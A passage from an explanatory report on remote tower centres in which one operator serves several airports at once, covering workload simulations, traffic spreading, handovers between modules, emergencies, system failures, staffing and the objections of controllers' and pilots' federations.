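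Adding a third event sometimes raised the difficulty rating. For example, giving a clearance during a conflict at one airport already averaged 7.6, and observers rated it higher when an aircraft was also on approach. In other combinations, two events were so difficult that a third did not change the rating.

DLR used heavy traffic to force movements to coincide, and observers also rated any situation they thought could arise only because one person served both airports. The results therefore don't mean that a quarter of ordinary work is critical. Some averages probably come from only a few ratings. The results are more useful as a list of situations to avoid than as a measure of risk.

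The amount of traffic one person can handle also depends partly on the module's display. When controllers had to switch the panorama from one airport to the other, observers rated 22 pairs as impossible at least once, compared with five pairs when both airports stayed visible.

The ratings are much worse than in the Lithuanian simulation, where they never rose above 4 on a similar scale, even with six movements. A likely reason is that the Lithuanian scenarios had daylight, clear skies, calm wind and normal operations throughout. Together, the two studies suggest that two movements with a complication can be harder than five or six without one, but they don't prove it, because they also used different equipment and controllers.

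Researchers have since tried to replace such ratings with something easier to measure. In *Validation of Controller Workload Predictors at Conventional and Remote Towers*, Josefsson, Meyer and colleagues (2020) counted tasks such as arrivals and taxiing in a field study that included multiple mode. They weighted each type of task by the time controllers spent talking about it. This is a sensible weight because talking time is easy to record and talking interferes with other work, but it misses the time a controller spends silently watching a light aircraft whose pilot seems unsure of the way.

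Given all these factors, no single number of airports or movements will be safe everywhere. Hagl and colleagues call it "unwise and even dangerous" to think that anyone could determine such a number. Limits like SESAR's can still help a provider decide which airports to consider combining, but the provider then has to check the particular pair.

### Spreading the traffic

Providers can reduce overlap without reducing traffic. EASA distinguishes between what they can do well in advance, what they can do once flight plans are available, and what the operator can do in the moment.

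#### In advance

The simplest measure is to combine airports whose busy periods differ. EASA recommends also considering the weather, terrain, runway directions and type of service at each airport. A supervisor can then plan which airports go to which module, and when. SESAR's proposed planning tool for supervisors accounts for traffic, weather, maintenance and each controller's qualifications, and may let the supervisor try combinations. The tool Gustavsson describes has separate load profiles for each airport and runway, and for arrivals and departures.

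A provider can also ask airlines to change their timetables. Dahlberg and colleagues treat this as a mathematical problem. They limit how many flights can be moved, how far each flight can be shifted, and how many airports each module can have. They then look for the timetable and the assignment of airports to modules that need the fewest modules.

If flights cannot be rescheduled and a module can serve at most two airports, it is easy to work out how to use the fewest modules. The solution is to form as many pairs as possible from airports that never clash, with no airport in more than one pair. Each pair shares a module, and each remaining airport gets its own. With up to three airports per module, the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known method can quickly solve every large case. This hardly matters for a centre with five airports, because a computer can try all the combinations.

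The choice of five-minute slots matters more. If two airports both have a departure at 07:00, moving one of them to 07:05 removes the clash from the model. But if each departure needs ten minutes of the controller's attention, the two still overlap for five minutes. To keep them fully apart, the airline would have to move its flight by ten minutes, plus a margin for delays. Passengers would probably accept this, but the aircraft's rotation might be too tight.

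#### On the day

Once flight plans are available, the operator can work out the likely order of movements at both airports and see when they will coincide. EASA suggests that the provider can then delay a flight at its origin. This is usually better than delaying it near its destination, because an aircraft waiting on the ground burns little or no fuel. Delaying flights at their origin works best for airlines, because the pilot of a light aircraft may not decide to fly until an hour beforehand, after the day's plan is complete.

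Removing all overlap would delay many flights even at quiet airports. In the example with 7,500 movements each, about one movement in five would begin while the other airport was active. Four movements a day at each airport would therefore have to wait, for about five minutes each. Sequential operation would cause roughly this much delay. A provider that only wants to keep landings and take-offs from coinciding would have to delay far fewer flights, usually for only a minute or two.

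#### In the moment

A controller can make the final adjustments by delaying an engine start, or by having an arriving aircraft slow down or fly a holding pattern. Controllers already do this at single airports. The provider can also bring in a colleague or move one airport to another module.

A flight information officer has to rely on pilots to wait voluntarily. If the officer tells a pilot at B that a snowplough is on the runway, the pilot will wait because the danger is obvious. But a landing at A does not endanger an aircraft at B, so the pilot at B has no safety reason to wait for it.

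If a flight needs a clearance to enter controlled airspace, a neighbouring controller can help by issuing it a few minutes later. This doesn't work for a light aircraft that stays outside controlled airspace. An officer with authority over vehicles can also keep a plough or an inspection car off the runway until a busy moment has passed. These measures reduce the officer's workload, but two pilots can still land at different airports in the same minute.

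Flight information officers cannot make a pilot wait, so centres that use them have to spread out more of their traffic in advance, by choosing suitable pairs of airports and agreeing timetables with airlines. These centres should also be careful about using limits from simulations in which controllers could hold traffic back. The pairs at Bodø have some margin because their traffic is far below SESAR's figures, but that margin will shrink if Avinor later combines three airports or adds busier ones.

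## What happens when one airport becomes busy or has an emergency?

Even a well-chosen pair of airports sometimes produces more work than one operator can handle. A student pilot may start practising landings at one airport just as two arrivals approach the other, or an aircraft may burst a tyre on the runway. The main remedy is to split the pair by moving one airport to another module, where a colleague takes it over. EASA recommends multiple mode only when the provider is certain that the operator can manage the workload. At most centres, that certainty probably depends on being able to split the pair in time.

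A split is itself work, however, and some of it falls on the person who is already too busy.

### How a split works

A centre with several modules can appoint a supervisor, who assigns airports and staff to modules and monitors traffic, weather and equipment at all the airports. In a small centre, a controller on duty may do this job while also serving airports.

Either the supervisor or the operator may be the first to notice that too much traffic is coming. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's concept document for centres, the operator has a planning tool that covers up to two hours ahead, and the supervisor has another for the whole centre. ATC Network's *Remote and Digital Towers* (2023) describes a prototype that alerts the supervisor when an operator's expected workload nears a critical level. The supervisor then asks whether the operator wants help. An operator can also request a split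 directly. This is important because forecasts rely on flight plans, and a light aircraft that calls without one adds to the operator's work before it appears in any forecast.

The supervisor next looks for a free module and a colleague with a validation for the airport. Normally the supervisor starts the process and decides which airport goes where, but the operator begins the transfer when it is convenient. This makes sense because the operator knows whether an aircraft is about to land or a driver is waiting for an answer.

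The handover itself has four steps in the SESAR concept:

- The colleague's module opens the airport, and both modules now show the same information about it.
- The colleague watches and listens to the radio for a while, and the two talk through the situation using a checklist.
- The colleague checks that every critical system works, and must not take the airport if one doesn't.
- The colleague accepts the airport with a single action, which transfers all its systems at once.

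Responsibility passes at the last step, so the person taking over decides when the handover is complete. The airport's picture and radio transfer in a single action, so that one operator doesn't have the picture while the other has the radio.

Each centre writes its own checklist, which would normally cover the runway in use, the weather, any faults, and the position of every aircraft and vehicle. The most important item is what the operator has agreed with each pilot and driver, since the screens may not show it. For example, the colleague may learn only from the briefing that a plough driver has permission to stay on the runway until a particular aircraft calls.

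SESAR sets no standard length for the handover. In the Irish trial, it began 20 minutes ahead. Two colleagues in the same room with the same pictures should need much less time, but the one taking over still has to become familiar with the traffic. Until then, the first operator is responsible for both airports and must also brief the second, so the first operator's workload probably rises before it falls.

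It is difficult to judge when to split the airports among more controllers. An operator who waits until traffic is heavy has no time to brief anyone, but a supervisor who splits them at every sign of a peak ties up colleagues for traffic that may never come.

### Merging

Merging reverses this procedure. When traffic at an airport falls, or the airport opens for the day, an operator adds that airport to those already on the module. The person taking over ends up with more work, so the listening period is at least as important as in a split. EASA wants providers to define when and how operators may split and merge, and to have the procedures approved. It also advises providers to consider how switching between airports affects fatigue and mental availability.

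A centre should probably merge two airports under one controller at a lower traffic level than the one at which it splits them. Suppose it splits them when it expects more than six movements at once and merges them again at six. If traffic varied between six and seven, the controllers would keep handing one airport back and forth. Waiting until traffic falls to four would avoid most of these handovers but occupy the second controller for longer.

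### The 2021 trial

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Frequentis tested splitting and merging in a simulated centre in Braunschweig in November and December 2021. According to DLR's *Remote Tower Center instead of airport towers* (2022), Lithuanian and Polish controllers served a total of 15 simulated airports. However, *Airports of the Future*, a Frequentis article in Airport Industry-News, reports that two real modules handled up to six of these airports, while the other nine and their controllers were simulated for the supervisor.

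*Active supervision in a Remote Tower Center*, by Friedrich, Timmermann and Jakobi, reports a study of eight Lithuanian and seven Polish controllers. They worked in groups of three, with one as supervisor and two at the modules, and changed places after each run. After about 40 minutes of training per person, each group did six runs of about an hour. Small airports had four to six movements an hour, and mid-sized ones had about 12.

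Each module could show three airports, and each controller at a module was validated for four. Billund and Budapest were the only airports for which both controllers were validated, so they could pass only these two to each other.

#### The supervisor's tool

The tool listed the opening hours, weather, traffic and technical status of all 15 airports. It also showed the centre's six modules, four of them simulated, and a pool of ten controllers with their validations. DLR reports that the tool combined the number of arrivals and departures with the expected mix of traffic. If it predicted too much work for one controller, it helped the supervisor find a spare module and a suitable colleague. Supervisors and controllers could also exchange silent messages on a notification board, so they didn't have to hear another voice while listening to the radio.

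The tool warned the supervisor when it forecast more than eight simultaneous movements on a module. That threshold is high compared with SESAR's limits of six for two airports and four for three. If both count movements the same way, a controller could be well over SESAR's limit before the supervisor got a warning.

#### The results

The runs included expected and unexpected traffic peaks, airports that opened or closed, an aircraft that blocked a runway, and a controller who had to leave. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how well they could handle each event. Ratings up to 3 meant the work went smoothly, middle ratings meant awareness was adequate, the next range meant only that they could still control the situation safely, and a 10 meant it was unsafe.

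| | Supervisors | Controllers at the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings given | 370 | 296 |
| Smooth (3 or lower) | 328 (89%) | 233 (79%) |
| Only safely controllable | 1 (under 1%) | 32 (11%) |

Most events went well, but the controllers at the modules found them harder than the supervisors did. The two groups differed most on expected traffic peaks, when the supervisor sees heavy traffic coming and moves an airport to another module before it arrives. This was the only event that the controllers at the modules did not, on average, rate as smooth.

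That result is a concern for the concept, because splits for expected peaks should be the easiest. One possible reason is that the supervisor starts these splits and may interrupt a controller at a bad moment. Controllers can ask for help themselves during unexpected peaks, and the average rating for those was better. But the comparison between supervisors and controllers is rough, since supervisors gave ratings straight after each event and controllers gave them at the end of the run.

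In a separate questionnaire, most participants agreed that a supervisor was a suitable addition to the centre and that the tool helped while they were splitting or merging. They were neutral about the procedures and did not feel the tool helped them prepare. Preparing a split largely means choosing the time, the airport and the colleague, so supervisors probably still found the timing hard. Friedrich and colleagues had encouraged participants to try different approaches, and think this left the procedures unclear and affected the answers. A Polish controller quoted by ATC Network was more positive, and felt comfortable because the supervisor helped balance the workload.

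The trial is good evidence that controllers can pass airports to each other during a busy hour. But Friedrich and colleagues relied on questionnaires and did not track workload from minute to minute, so their results cannot show how long the extra work of a handover lasts or how early a supervisor should start one. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the planning tools in its simulations of remote tower centres had flight plans for every movement, including those under visual flight rules. Real forecasts would be worse, especially at airports with many light aircraft.

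### A sudden rush at Bodø

Indra's simulations for Avinor covered a flight information officer serving two or three quiet airports when traffic at one of them suddenly picks up. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Indra concluded that the officer needs to be able to hand an airport to a colleague.

After trying several concepts and mock-ups, Avinor and Indra chose a design that lets the operator reassign an airport during the shift when the workload rises. They also set criteria for when multiple mode may start and when it must stop. These help because an operator who is barely coping may be reluctant to ask for help, and with a fixed rule they don't have to admit to being overloaded.

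The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives two accounts of when the simulations took place. In one, Indra ran them after the live trial had begun; in the other, Avinor launched the trial because the simulations had succeeded. The second is more likely, since officers needed a way to hand over airports from the first day. Neither account includes traffic figures or handover times, so the simulations support the need to split up the airports quickly but don't show how quickly officers at Bodø can do it.

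Bringing in a colleague quickly matters more at Bodø than at a centre with controllers, because controllers can hold traffic back until the colleague is ready. Indra (2022) presented a supervisor's tool called the Remote Tower Planner, but it is for medium- to long-term planning and is of little help with a sudden rush.

Bodø has more desks than airports, so it could split all four pairs of airports at once if four more qualified officers were free.

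### An emergency at one airport

EASA lists three things an operator can do when an emergency at one airport takes up too much attention: delay or stop traffic at the other airports, split off the airport with the emergency, and ask a qualified colleague for help. An operator can combine them, and delaying or stopping traffic is usually the quickest.

Suppose a controller serves airports A and B. An aircraft bursts a tyre while landing at A and stops on the runway. At B, one aircraft is 12 miles out and another is about to taxi. The controller alerts the rescue service at A and keeps other traffic off the runway there.

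#### Hold traffic elsewhere

The controller tells the pilot on the ground at B to wait and puts the arriving aircraft in a holding pattern. At 120 knots, that aircraft would otherwise land in six minutes. A flight information officer would have to arrange these delays through a neighbouring unit or the airport's management.

If the arriving aircraft is only two miles from B when the tyre bursts, it will land within a minute, too soon for a colleague to take over. The controller has to either watch the landing while dealing with A, or tell the pilot to go around and then handle another approach a few minutes later.

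#### Isolate the affected airport

The controller keeps airport A, which has the emergency, and hands over airport B to a colleague. The SESAR Joint Undertaking advises against handing over the emergency in most cases, presumably because the controller already knows what has happened and who has been told. The situation at B is easier to explain, especially once its traffic is on hold.

The supervisor finds a module and a colleague, prepares the colleague, and makes sure B's technical status is available. Either controller can then start the transfer. Meanwhile, the supervisor can phone the neighbouring air traffic units and the fire brigade so the controller can concentrate on the runway and the radio.

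An emergency is much easier to isolate when there is some warning. If the pilot of an aircraft 20 minutes from airport A reports an engine failure, the centre may be able to transfer airport B to another controller before the aircraft arrives.

#### Call a colleague

The controller may be too stressed to hand anything over. The supervisor then helps at the module or finds another controller to help, and a colleague may relieve the first controller after the emergency.

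DLR notes in its picture caption *Thanks to a new suite of tools, the supervisor has an overview* that two controllers are normally on duty to support each other. In a remote centre, each works alone, and the supervisor provides the second pair of eyes if necessary. But in the design Friedrich and colleagues tested, the supervisor has to go to the modules to see what is happening, because the panorama and radar picture are available only there.

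Friedrich and colleagues also conclude that the supervisor should be more of a planner and dispatcher than a backup controller. It would be hard for a supervisor to fill that role while sitting beside one controller during an emergency, because nobody would then be planning for the rest of the centre. The problem is worse in a small centre where the supervisor also serves airports.

#### If nobody is free

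If no module or colleague is free, the supervisor arranges to cut traffic at B to a minimum until one becomes available. In the worst case, B has to close. A burst tyre at A can therefore delay or divert passengers at B, which would not happen if each airport had its own operator.

Trials provide little evidence of how often this would work smoothly. The 2021 trial included a blocked runway, which is similar to this example, but none of its nine types of event was a fire or a crash. EASA calls for adequate and recurrent training for such situations, which is sensible because an operator may go years without a real one.

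### Loss of picture, radio or data link

EASA asks providers to plan for technical failures that affect one airport, some or all of the airports on a module, or the whole centre.

| What fails | Airports affected | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| A camera or data link at airport A | A directly, B through the extra work | Limit traffic at A, and split if necessary |
| A module | Every airport on it | Move them to a spare module |
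| Equipment that several modules share | Several, perhaps on different modules | Limit or stop traffic, and use backup systems |
| The whole centre | All of them | Stop the service, and redirect aircraft |

When part of the system fails, the operator follows a checklist, limits traffic as needed, reports the fault to a technician, and informs others affected. If this becomes too much work, the SESAR Joint Undertaking has the operator stop all movements at both airports until the consequences are clear. Traffic can then resume at a lower level, with a colleague's help or after the airports are split between operators. A broken camera at one airport can thus stop flights at the other, even though everything there still works.

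#### Picture

A frozen picture is harder to notice than a blank screen because it can look normal, particularly at a quiet airport where nothing has moved for half an hour. An operator with two airports may take longer to notice it. EASA therefore includes frozen pictures and excessive video delay among the failures to plan for. An automatic alarm is a better safeguard than relying on the operator to notice that the picture has frozen.

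#### Radio and data links

Cross-coupled frequencies can spread a radio problem from one airport to another. If a pilot at one airport has a stuck transmit button, the noise also blocks the other airport's channel until the operator uncouples the frequencies.

The signal lamp is the backup for a failed aircraft radio, but the operator controls it over the same network as the data link to the airport, so it may be useless if that link fails. A second link helps only if it doesn't share a cable, power supply or other weak point with the first. EASA therefore recommends considering how failures could combine, and keeping the systems for different airports as independent as practical.

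#### A module or the whole centre

If a module fails, the operator may be able to continue at a spare one. The operator needs help during the move, but not necessarily a second person afterwards. SESAR recommends keeping a spare module that is not used in daily service.

A spare module does not help if the whole centre fails, for example because of a fire or a cyber attack. Airports that used to be independent then lose their service together. This is especially serious for a flight that has chosen a nearby airport as its alternate, the place to land if the destination is unavailable, because the same centre may serve both.

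EASA wants providers to tell airlines about this risk so they can choose suitable alternates. It also suggests that authorities could require an airport with an independent service within a certain distance. Both measures help aircraft land elsewhere but don't restore the lost service.

IFATCA lists system failures among the problems that still lack credible solutions. This claim is too broad for the failure of a single module, which a spare can credibly solve, but more reasonable for the failure of a whole centre. SESAR's simulations included only a limited number of failures, so they provide little evidence either way.

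### How many people have to be on standby?

An overloaded controller can hand over an airport only if another qualified controller is free, which limits how far a centre can cut its staff. Suppose a centre has 16 airports in groups of four, and each controller holds validations for the four airports in one group. In single mode, with one controller per airport, the centre needs 16 controllers on duty. If each controller handles two airports, it needs eight. Adding one spare controller per group raises the total to 12, so the reduction from single mode is 25% rather than 50%.

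This happens to match SESAR's estimate of the saving, but the example leaves out breaks. A spare controller who is covering for a resting colleague is not free to handle an emergency.

Suppose each pair needs splitting 5% of the time, independently of the others. Both pairs in a group would then need splitting at once 0.25% of the time. Across the four groups, a pair would be left without a spare controller for about ten minutes in a 16-hour day. Snow or fog would make this worse, because it can make several pairs busy at the same time.

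If every spare controller could serve all 16 airports, two would do slightly better than the four in the example. The SESAR Joint Undertaking requires spare controllers to hold validations for every airport in the centre. But it assumed in its simulations that one person can hold validations for only four airports, so a centre with more than four could not meet the requirement as written. It would need spare controllers for each group of airports, and more of them in total.

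A centre needs fewer of these people if it can give the extra airport to a controller whose own pair is quiet. This was possible in the 2021 trial because each module could take a third airport. It works best when the groups of airports are busy at different hours.

Small centres can save the least on staffing. A centre with only two airports needs two people if it must be able to split the airports between them at any time, the same number as in single mode. It saves staff only if the second person can do other useful work and still be at the desk within a few minutes.

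## What new errors does serving several airports create, and are the controllers' objections sound?

Multiple mode adds only one new kind of error, confusion between airports, in which the operator, a pilot or a driver treats something at one airport as if it concerned the other. Overload, crowded radio channels and misleading equipment also occur at single airports, but a second airport makes them more likely or widens their effects. The controllers' federation IFATCA and two pilots' federations oppose multiple mode, largely because of these hazards. They are right about most of the hazards, but some of their arguments apply to any remote tower centre, and others assume more traffic than a pair of quiet airports usually has.

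### The six hazards on the Bodø list

In April 2025, Duestad listed six new risks of multiple mode. The list gives no examples, so those in the table are invented, with A and B as the two airports.

| Hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| The officer speaks to the wrong aircraft or vehicle, at the wrong airport | The officer wants an inspection car off A's runway but calls the car at B. The one at A stays where it is. |
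| Someone at the wrong airport acts on a message | The officer tells a pilot at A that the runway is free. A pilot at B thinks the message is for them and taxies out in front of a snowplough. |
| The officer mixes up the two airports | The officer sees an empty runway in A's panorama and reports that B's runway is free. |
| The workload becomes too high | The officer is busy with two student pilots at A and forgets to tell a pilot landing at B about a vehicle on the runway. |
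| The radio has too little capacity | A deer runs onto B's runway while a pilot at A is reading back a long clearance on the linked frequency. The officer can't warn the pilot landing at B until the channel is free. |
| The system gives wrong or misleading information | B's wind sensor is stuck on an old reading, and the officer passes it on. |

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A driver who gets a call meant for someone else will probably answer that they aren't on the runway. If a pilot at B reads back a message meant for A, the officer can hear the mistake.

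Readback doesn't help if the officer has looked at the wrong picture. The pilot at B correctly repeats that B's runway is free, and both of them use the right airport name, so nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake. The pilot may still see the plough, but perhaps too late in fog or darkness. Mixing up the airports is therefore probably the most dangerous of the six hazards, at least each time it happens. Electronic strips that mark a runway as occupied, like those in the Irish trial, would be a better safeguard than readback.

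Duestad expects training, along with suitable equipment and procedures, to increase the officers' capacity in line with the extra work. This is a reasonable answer to overload, since controllers in the trials handled more traffic as they gained practice. It is less convincing for mix-ups, because experienced people also make them, often when a task is so familiar that they no longer think about it.

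### Boredom

The opposite danger, which Duestad also names, is that officers with too little to do become bored or complacent.

A controller serving two airports still has long quiet periods. If each airport has 7,500 movements a year, spread at random over a 16-hour day, a movement begins at one or the other every 23 minutes on average. About three gaps a day last more than an hour, compared with nearly six at a single airport. Real timetables probably leave longer gaps around midday, because flights cluster in the morning and evening.

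Boredom can cause the same errors as overload. Suppose an officer lets a car onto B's runway for an inspection and then hears nothing from either airport for 40 minutes. When a pilot calls, the officer may have forgotten the car.

The critics partly agree with the providers on this point. IFATCA's *Remote Tower Policy* (2024) acknowledges that controllers who work alone at quiet airports may be under-stimulated and have fewer chances to learn, and it counts the presence of colleagues as an advantage of remote centres.

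### Who objects, and how firmly

IFATCA's original policy was that employers should not require controllers to serve more than one airport at once. After the 2023 conference, IFATCA's remote tower task force, set up in 2017, discussed how to oppose multiple mode in principle while taking part in talks about it (IFATCA, 2024).

At the April 2024 conference in Singapore, IFATCA's technical committee proposed a milder statement, that the federation does not support simultaneous service. The proposal listed 12 unresolved issues, including radio confusion, system failures, and the lack of an agreed definition of a low-density airport. Members accepted the statement as provisional policy, although according to IFATCA, most if not all member associations still opposed simultaneous service. They softened the wording because they feared that a flat ban would exclude the federation from discussions.

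For the 2025 conference in Abu Dhabi, the committee drafted a shorter version that bases the opposition on a lack of knowledge about the hazards, effects and risks. This change is significant because a provider can respond to a lack of knowledge with data. NìRìada (2025), in *IFATCA 64TH Annual Conference*, lists the simultaneous operation of remote towers among the conference's policy decisions but does not give the final wording.

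The papers prepared for the April 2026 conference in Bucharest show IFATCA working on remote towers without reopening the question of simultaneous service. The technical committee's topics for the year, listed in van der Sanden's *Report of the EVPT* (2026), do not include it. The task force had decided to write an information package for member associations and to join the groups that draft rules and guidance. IFATCA's *DATS* (2026) reports that the federation has two seats in a working group of the UN's civil aviation organisation and one in EASA's expert group on remote towers. CANSO asked about the federation's concerns and then invited it to help update the guidance for providers. The task force considers the move to "a more talkative direction" a success.

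The 2026 conference also seems to have accepted cameras as a substitute for the view from the window. IFATCA's *Review of Policy ADME 2.6* (2026) recommended the change, after members had rejected a similar proposal in 2025 because they feared employers would force them to use cameras in unsuitable conditions. By September, IFATCA's *Human Performance and Safety Considerations for Digital Air Traffic Services for Aerodrome* (2026) described approved camera systems as acceptable under IFATCA policy. That paper, written for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, does not mention multiple mode. IFATCA has become more open to remote towers, but none of these papers withdraws its objection to one controller serving several airports at once.

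#### Pilots and other unions

The international and European airline pilots' federations, IFALPA and ECA, also oppose multiple mode. In *Remote Towers* (2025), they say that too little experience and scientific evidence support it, especially on human performance. They also point out that combined frequencies require new phrases and radio routines. They have no such objection to sequential operation, which they treat as a way of working in single mode.

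The European pilots' position seems to have hardened. *The Human Dimension in Remote Tower Operations* (2017), a position paper by a European expert group, reported that ECA opposed simultaneous service unless backup systems and regulation covered the failure of a whole centre. The 2025 paper rejects multiple mode without making that exception. The expert group also reported that professional staff associations did not support simultaneous service by one person because of its effects on workload and situational awareness. The group itself considered sequential operation feasible if the work was suitably organised.

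The International Transport Workers' Federation took a similar position after a conference in London. It reported that its air traffic unions were firmly against simultaneous service, though delegates stressed that they did not oppose new technology.

These organisations speak mainly for controllers and airline pilots, so their positions can't be taken as the views of Norwegian flight information officers. The risk of a mistaken landing clearance doesn't apply to these officers, who can't give one, but the arguments about divided attention are stronger for them because they can't make pilots wait.

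### Names, runway numbers and local procedures

In one of IFATCA's examples, a controller serves "City" and "Metro" airports, which both have runways 27L and 27R. An aircraft cleared to land on 27L at City begins an approach to 27L at Metro. This is unlikely unless the airports are very close together, since the pilot is navigating to a known destination. A more realistic danger is that a pilot already approaching Metro mistakes a clearance meant for an aircraft at City for their own and lands on an occupied runway.

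The usual remedies are to say the airport's name and to avoid combining airports with similar runways. IFATCA objects that longer messages fill the channel. Suppose a name adds one second to a message, and each movement needs ten messages. The names would then take up about 1% of the channel's time at four movements an hour, and nearly 6% at SESAR's peak of 20. The objection has some force at busier airports, but little at quiet ones.

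Controllers may also apply one airport's procedures at the other. In one IFATCA example, pilots at one airport follow green taxiway lights, while those at the other need explicit taxi instructions. A controller could tell a pilot at the second airport to follow lights that aren't there. Few quiet airports have such lights, but IFATCA's other examples could happen almost anywhere. A controller might forget that construction has closed a runway, or leave out a local noise rule.

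The main response is to make equipment and procedures as similar as possible. LFV reported that having the same desk and a single centre-wide operations manual made it easier for its controllers to work at more airports. IFATCA also supports standard controls, citing a 2011 incident in which the first officer of a Boeing 737-700 turned the rudder trim control by mistake while trying to let the captain back into the cockpit. The trim control was where the door control had been on the 737-500, the version on which the first officer had trained. The aircraft banked steeply and lost about 6,300 feet.

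However, standardisation removes clues about which airport a controller is serving. In separate towers, the different views and desks act as reminders, and IFATCA worries about losing them. A standardised system can still provide reminders if each airport has the same controls in the same places but its own colour and name on the screen.

The pictures can also differ in scale. If one airport's camera is closer to the runway, the same type of airliner looks bigger there than at the other airport. IFATCA argues that constantly adjusting to this may tire or confuse controllers. This is plausible, but IFATCA gives no measurements. A provider could reduce the problem by choosing similar camera positions, or by combining airports whose pictures already have a similar scale.

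### Can a person follow more than four moving objects?

IFATCA also cites a laboratory finding that people can attentively track only about four moving objects, and warns that a controller serving several airports may have to follow more.

In a typical experiment of this kind, a participant sees identical dots on a screen, and some of them flash to mark them as targets. Then all the dots look the same again and move unpredictably for several seconds. When they stop, the participant has to pick out the targets. People can usually pick out up to about four targets correctly and make more mistakes beyond that.

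The study IFATCA quotes, by Fougnie and Marois, starts from this limit. Visual memory has a similar limit of about four objects, and the researchers tested whether limited attention explains it. Participants memorised visual information, tracked moving objects, and then had to recall the information. The researchers varied the difficulty of the tracking and compared the drop in performance with the drop when the second task was another visual memory task or a verbal one. They concluded that attention explains only part of the memory limit, and that more general limits and limits specific to each task also contribute.

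The number four does not carry over directly to air traffic. The dots have no names and move unpredictably, so a participant who loses a target cannot find it again. An aircraft has a call sign and a flight strip, usually has a label on the surveillance picture, and mostly follows an expected route. An operator can look away for 20 seconds and then find the aircraft by its label. Alerts can also draw attention to a problem the operator hasn't noticed. With such aids, controllers at busy single airports routinely handle more than four aircraft, which would be impossible if four were a firm limit.

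The finding is more relevant when these aids are missing. A light aircraft without a flight plan or a working transponder may have no label, and vehicles and people on foot may not have one either. The conclusion about memory may also matter, because if tracking and remembering compete for some of the same mental resources, following a student pilot at airport A could make it harder to remember a car at airport B. But dots on a screen are very different from airport traffic, so this would need a test with realistic traffic.

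How often more than four aircraft or vehicles are moving at once depends on the traffic. If movements again come at random and last ten minutes each, two airports with 7,500 movements a year each would have more than four in progress for only about half an hour a year. With 40,000 movements each, they would have more than four in progress 8% of the time. Vehicles and timetable peaks would raise both figures. The argument is weak for pairs as quiet as those at Bodø, but more serious near the top of SESAR's range.

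### Missed events and the accident record

The most direct concern about divided attention is that the controller may be looking elsewhere when a problem appears. IFATCA argues that a controller watching another airport may warn a pilot about smoke or a landing gear problem late, or not at all.

The answer to this objection is to keep critical moments at different airports from coinciding. IFATCA itself, drawing on EASA's guidance, says that controllers should avoid simultaneous arrivals and describes how they can do so. This is closer to a condition for multiple mode than a reason to reject it, though flight information officers would find the condition harder to meet.

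A missed approach, or go-around, is harder to plan for. If the controller has to give new instructions and check that the pilot follows them, an aircraft approaching the other airport gets less attention. IFATCA suggests changing the published missed approach route as little as possible, and publishing such routes for visual flights too. The pilot would then already know where to go, which makes this a practical remedy for one of the combinations that observers in the German simulation rated as hardest.

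Light aircraft can also be hard to spot before they reach the runway, because they are small and may join the traffic from various directions. In an ordinary tower, the controller can walk around the cabin to look for them, while a remote controller depends on where the cameras can point. IFATCA acknowledges that extra cameras and radar labels can help, but warns that too many tools without clear procedures could overload the controller with information. Both points are fair. The provider has to show that a tool helps operators find aircraft sooner before counting it as a safeguard.

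#### Accidents in ordinary towers and control centres

IFATCA's two papers cite several accidents and incidents to show what happens when controllers lose track of traffic. None of them involves a remote tower:

- At Tenerife in 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway and 583 people died. IFATCA quotes a report that mentions confusion from two controllers using three frequencies.
- At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, a distracted controller did not notice that a coast guard aircraft had entered the runway, and an airliner hit it.
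- At Tulsa in the United States, a cargo aircraft landed on the runway parallel to the one for which it had a clearance. The investigators included the tower controller's failure to monitor the flight among the probable causes.
- Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, two aircraft collided while the controller was moving between workstations.

The Überlingen collision is the closest parallel. The controller, in Zurich, was handling an aircraft approaching Friedrichshafen as well as the traffic higher up. But the phones and the collision warning system were also partly out of service, so the accident does not show what divided attention would have done by itself.

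These cases show that distraction can be dangerous even with one airport, and it is reasonable to expect more distraction with two. They can't show how much the risk would rise. IFATCA could hardly have cited accidents from multiple mode, since EASA still knew of no operational use of it in 2023.

The trials provide more direct evidence. A controller in Ireland pressed the wrong radio button once, and Frequentis reported no mix-ups between airports. But the trials were too small to show how often such errors would happen in daily service.

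Incident reports may also miss many of these errors. An officer who names the wrong airport and immediately corrects it may not think it worth reporting. IFATCA calls for effective reporting systems and a culture in which staff can raise concerns openly. A provider could also look for unreported slips of this kind by listening to a sample of its radio recordings.

### Emergencies and alternate airports

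IFATCA gives two examples of an emergency at one airport affecting another. A fire at the first could divert more aircraft to the second than the second can handle, and a medical emergency could take up ambulances that the other airport needs. But these problems would also arise if each airport had its own controller. Multiple mode adds the problem that one controller must deal with both the emergency and the traffic elsewhere.

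A colleague can take over the other airport, but IFATCA cites a human factors specialist from a SESAR trial who saw controllers' workload rise for a few minutes during such transfers. The objection is therefore strongest for the first minutes of an unexpected emergency.

Pilots are more concerned about the loss of an entire centre. IFALPA and ECA point out that international flight planning rules assume that the alternate airport is independent of the destination. Suppliers and providers stress that their systems have backups, typically three independent communication lines. The pilots reply that this makes a failure less likely but doesn't give an aircraft anywhere to land if the centre still closes. They want regulators to prohibit choosing an alternate served from the same centre as the destination, unless procedures guarantee access to a runway without delay.

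This argument is sound, but it applies to remote centres in general, including one with 14 airports and 14 operators. Multiple mode adds a smaller version of the problem, because a failed module or a sudden illness can interrupt service at two airports at once. Neighbouring airports are often natural alternates for each other, so a provider should consider this when choosing pairs.

### Waiting for evidence, and pressure to save money

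IFATCA also argues, more generally, that nobody knows enough about multiple mode to introduce it safely. The trials do not establish the accident rate, but this is a weak reason to wait. Simulations are poor at revealing rare errors in routine work, so a provider that waited for complete knowledge before starting live service would never start. The missing evidence is a better reason to begin with very quiet airports and keep a colleague available.

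The unions also worry about cost pressure. According to Aviation Week's *Transport Workers Express Concerns Over Remote Towers*, the transport workers' federation wants enforceable rules against unsafe operations under such pressure. IFATCA's members also fear that some providers are introducing multiple mode too early. This may be the unions' best point, even though they have jobs to protect. Every split needs a second person, which reduces the saving and gives managers a reason to discourage splitting.

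Avinor's fixed criteria for stopping multiple mode partly answer the controllers' objections, but they protect the operator only if managers can't quietly relax them during staff shortages.

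## What do regulators require before one person may serve several airports?

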